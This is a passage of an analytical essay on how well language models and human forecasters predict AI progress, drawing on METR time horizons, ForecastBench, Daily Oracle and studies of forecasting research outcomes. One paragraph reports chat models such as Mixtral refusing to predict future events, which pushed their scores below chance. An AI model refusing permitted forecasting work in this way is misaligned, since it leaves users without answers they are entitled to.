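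Small differences in a fast trend's growth rate also lead to very different forecasts. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours. It would reach about 16 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, and 40 if it doubled every four. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, METR had measured about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. That judgment may have been premature, since the margin of error on METR's estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours.

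### Expectations inherited from old text

Expectations about AI can quickly go out of date, as they did in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems each with a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems.

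As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher in July 2026 asks a base model whose training text ended in December 2024 whether AI will solve a Millennium problem by the end of the year. If the prompt asks for a percentage, the best continuation is the number a writer in 2024 would have given, probably a very low one. A prompt that looks like an archive of resolved questions might do no better, because the answer was "No" in every earlier year. If the researcher samples news reports dated January 2027, the model has to invent two years of progress, and the AI systems in its reports might well resemble the chatbots of 2024.

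A base model could avoid this mistake. Text from 2024 also records how much AI had improved since 2020, so a model could learn that later documents describe stronger AI. But pretraining rewards learning this trend only for the years the text covers.

Old text can also overestimate the pace of AI progress, as the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, did. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later data raised the estimate to about 75 percent. A base model would predict progress that is too fast if it continued a document in the style of *AI 2027*, and too slow if it continued a typical survey answer.

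Post-training could correct outdated expectations, because developers use newer text for it than for pretraining. Nemotron 3 Ultra's post-training data, for example, ends eight months after its pretraining data. Post-training could also add biases. If raters prefer sober answers, an assistant may learn to play down dramatic developments. An assistant trained on forecasting questions, most of which resolve no, may learn to expect that nothing will happen by the deadline. The size of these effects on questions about AI is unknown.

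### How accuracy falls as training text ages

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured how language models' accuracy declines on more recent events. Their benchmark, Daily Oracle, uses language models to turn each day's news into questions, such as which player will go on the injured list before a New York Mets game. The study used 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from January 2020 to December 2024. Over that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7 to 50.7 percent on the true-or-false questions and from 58.3 to 51.7 percent on the multiple-choice ones. The paper's headline figures of 21.55 and 11.33 percent express these falls as relative declines.

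These are the multiple-choice results for four models with known cutoffs. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 43% |

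Much of this accuracy does not reflect forecasting, because a model may remember the answer to a question from before its training cutoff. Accuracy starts to fall well before the cutoff. Claude's fell five points between 2022 and 2023, when its training text still covered the events. Dai and colleagues suggest that training text contains less about recent months than about earlier ones. After its cutoff, GPT-4's accuracy fell much faster than before on multiple-choice questions but more slowly on true-or-false ones, so the cutoff doesn't have a consistent effect.

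Giving models recent news articles improved their accuracy, but it still declined over time. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its cutoff than with no articles. Most models' accuracy declined over the years even when the prompt included the article containing the answer. Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' outdated representations, but the later questions may also have been harder or less clear.

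Daily Oracle also counts refusals as wrong answers. Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 58 to 36 percent, well below chance, largely because it declined to predict the future more often. Assistants typically refuse in this way, so the open models in the study were probably chat versions, and Daily Oracle probably can't show how base models' accuracy changes over time.

The study also doesn't measure calibration. A model that accounted for how out of date it was could stay calibrated by moving its probabilities toward the base rate, even as its accuracy fell to chance. An important open question for forecasting AI is whether base models or assistants make this adjustment better.

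### How well people have forecast AI

People have done badly enough that a language model could match them without being much use. In the 2022 tournament, participants gave low probabilities to the AI results that later occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
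| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A forecast of 2.3 percent for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. However, a single trend that ran faster than expected could have produced all four results, so they aren't independent failures.

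The superforecasters were too optimistic about some technologies, such as hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Their median forecast for its cost in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 resolved questions, they were about as accurate as the experts, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that extrapolation had an advantage, since many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

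Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI on benchmarks. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts on the same panel, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd attributes the error partly to misjudging the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, on which a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on employment or output by now.

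In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

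Less than three months later, in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The team changed its forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The team took this to mean that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, they had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even in their most aggressive model-based forecast.

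The new forecasts may be too early, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, the forecasts show how quickly a model's information about AI can become outdated. Claude Opus 5.5's stated cutoff is June 2026, so without search or newer documents in its prompt, it would have access only to the earlier forecasts.

### When would AI match the superforecasters?

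AI's forecasting ability is a useful test case because several groups have predicted when it would match that of top humans. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best language models' scores on ForecastBench. The best model trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 on the adjusted Brier score, and the leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extended forward, the line reaches the superforecasters' score in November 2026.

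Other predictions came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In a report published in February 2026, the panel predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the medians and some of the reasons for them.

| Forecast | Published | Predicted date |
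|---|---|---|
| Trend line, all questions | October 2025 | November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028) |
| Trend line, dataset questions | October 2025 | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) |
| Trend line, market questions | October 2025 | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) |
| LEAP superforecasters | February 2026 | 2028 |
| LEAP experts | February 2026 | 2030 |
| LEAP public | February 2026 | 2033 |

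The Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, a month earlier than the trend line implied. In July it reported that AI had probably matched them overall, four months early, although Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. On market questions, AI first ranked above the superforecasters in July, four months later than the trend line implied. Wilson similarly found no significant difference between bots and professionals in the Metaculus tournament in summer 2026.

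The trend line has therefore been more accurate than the panel so far. But the panel predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters, and a statistical tie doesn't show that it has. The superforecasters' median of 2028 could still be close if a new round of human forecasts puts people clearly ahead again.

The trend line may also have been right partly by luck. Bastani and colleagues fitted it to models with simple prompts and no news, but the Cassi AI system that led the July results searches for information and combines several models. On market questions, some of the models used to fit the line copied the market price from their prompts, so their scores were a poor measure of progress in forecasting.

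Some superforecasters on the panel expected AI to do well on ForecastBench for reasons unrelated to judgement, such as its easy access to weather and financial data. One thought the last stretch would be "brutally hard" because it required excellent calibration and knowing when not to be confident.

The training text of a base model with a February 2026 cutoff could have included all of these dates. If a prompt asked for the likely year, 2028 or 2030 would be a reasonable continuation if the prompt resembled a survey, and late 2026 would be reasonable if it resembled a technical analysis of ForecastBench.

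### Language-model forecasts about AI

Language models and people have made at least one of the same conspicuous mistakes about AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 both gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Averaging the human and AI forecasts wouldn't have helped, because they agreed. However, one surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is miscalibrated.

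Technology categories in general forecasting benchmarks provide little evidence about how well language models forecast AI progress. Daily Oracle's science and technology questions, for example, include the starting price of a Google phone and the number of US states in the path of an eclipse.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports a more relevant test. A model is given descriptions of two research ideas, such as two methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and has to predict which one did better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers took the ideas and results from conference papers, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, and tested it on 1,585 pairs with at least one idea published after its knowledge cutoff of June 2024.

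Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52 to 77 percent. The paper's description of the models before fine-tuning as no better than random guessing is a little harsh. Each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25 percent, so 52 percent may reflect some knowledge combined with a tendency to pick the idea in a particular position.

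On 45 pairs about language processing, the fine-tuned system was right on 29 and the majority vote of five experts was right on 22. A gap of seven pairs could easily be due to chance. The best expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight, would have brought the experts' total to 27. The system also scored 63.6 percent on ideas from unpublished projects, which is evidence that it wasn't just recalling results.

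Old text can bias a forecast about AI. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the abstracts of related papers, its accuracy on 600 test pairs fell from 42 to 38.8 percent, and they found that the abstracts biased it toward older ideas. Summaries of the full papers raised its accuracy to 53 percent and reduced the bias. A forecaster of AI progress therefore needs details about what worked, and a few search results may make the forecasts worse.

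Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering did not help. That version scored 48 percent, compared with 77 percent for the version trained on outcomes alone. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning examples, which GPT-4.1 had written itself, were poor. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that fine-tuning helps. Small fine-tuned models matched or beat leading models at comparing research ideas in natural language processing.

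Wen and colleagues use "base model" to mean their starting checkpoint, GPT-4.1, which is an assistant, so their study can't show how a true base model would perform. The study also scores choices between two methods rather than probabilities. A forecaster could be good at predicting which method will win and still be unable to predict when AI will reach a given level.

### Which findings carry over to AI

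The theoretical case for base models is weaker for AI progress than for ordinary news. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated on questions that resemble their training data. Questions about next year's AI differ systematically from that data because they concern systems stronger than any it describes. A base model could be perfectly calibrated on old questions about AI and still give too low a probability for every new one.

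Recalibration can make this worse. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 improved the superforecasters' median forecasts on ForecastBench. The same rule would have changed their 2.3 percent forecast for the mathematics olympiad to 0.15 percent and lowered the log score from −3.8 to −6.5. This is an extreme case, and the rule would have helped slightly on unlikely events that didn't happen. But a rule fitted to ordinary questions can't account for AI moving faster than the forecasters expect.

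Hedging toward 50 percent worsens scores on most questions, but it might improve them on questions about AI progress. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many AI milestones a 5 percent chance, and another moves halfway to 50 percent and gives each 27.5 percent. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score if more than about 16 percent of the milestones happen. An assistant that hedges out of habit could therefore seem to understand AI progress better than a bolder base model with the same information.

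Questions about AI progress have too few independent outcomes to measure calibration directly. For example, ten benchmark milestones might each have a 10 percent chance of happening and all depend on whether one trend speeds up. A forecaster who says 10 percent for each is right about the chances, but either none or all ten of the milestones will happen. The measured calibration error will be 0.1 or 0.9, and neither figure reflects the quality of the forecasts.

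Other findings probably do carry over, because many questions about AI are ordinary news questions, such as whether a legislature will pass an AI law or a company will release a model by a certain date. The tournament results should apply to these about as well as to other political and business questions. These questions may also become more important. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that politics and economics will increasingly shape how AI develops, and that people with good records of forecasting AI capabilities have done worse on those subjects.

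Searching for information should improve forecasts of AI progress as it does other forecasts, and may help more because facts about AI change so quickly. A base model might do well with just the latest benchmark scores in its prompt, since continuing a table of dated scores is close to what it was pretrained to do.

Researchers could test this now with the base and instruction-tuned versions of an older model. The training data for the smallest OLMo 2 model ends in December 2023, and many AI benchmark results from 2024 to 2026 are known. Researchers could ask both versions for probabilities of these results as of several past dates, with and without the scores available at the time, and compare the forecasts with a simple trend line. Because the outcomes share a trend, the test couldn't establish which version is better calibrated in general. It could show whether both underestimated progress,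 and whether providing the earlier scores corrected one more than the other.
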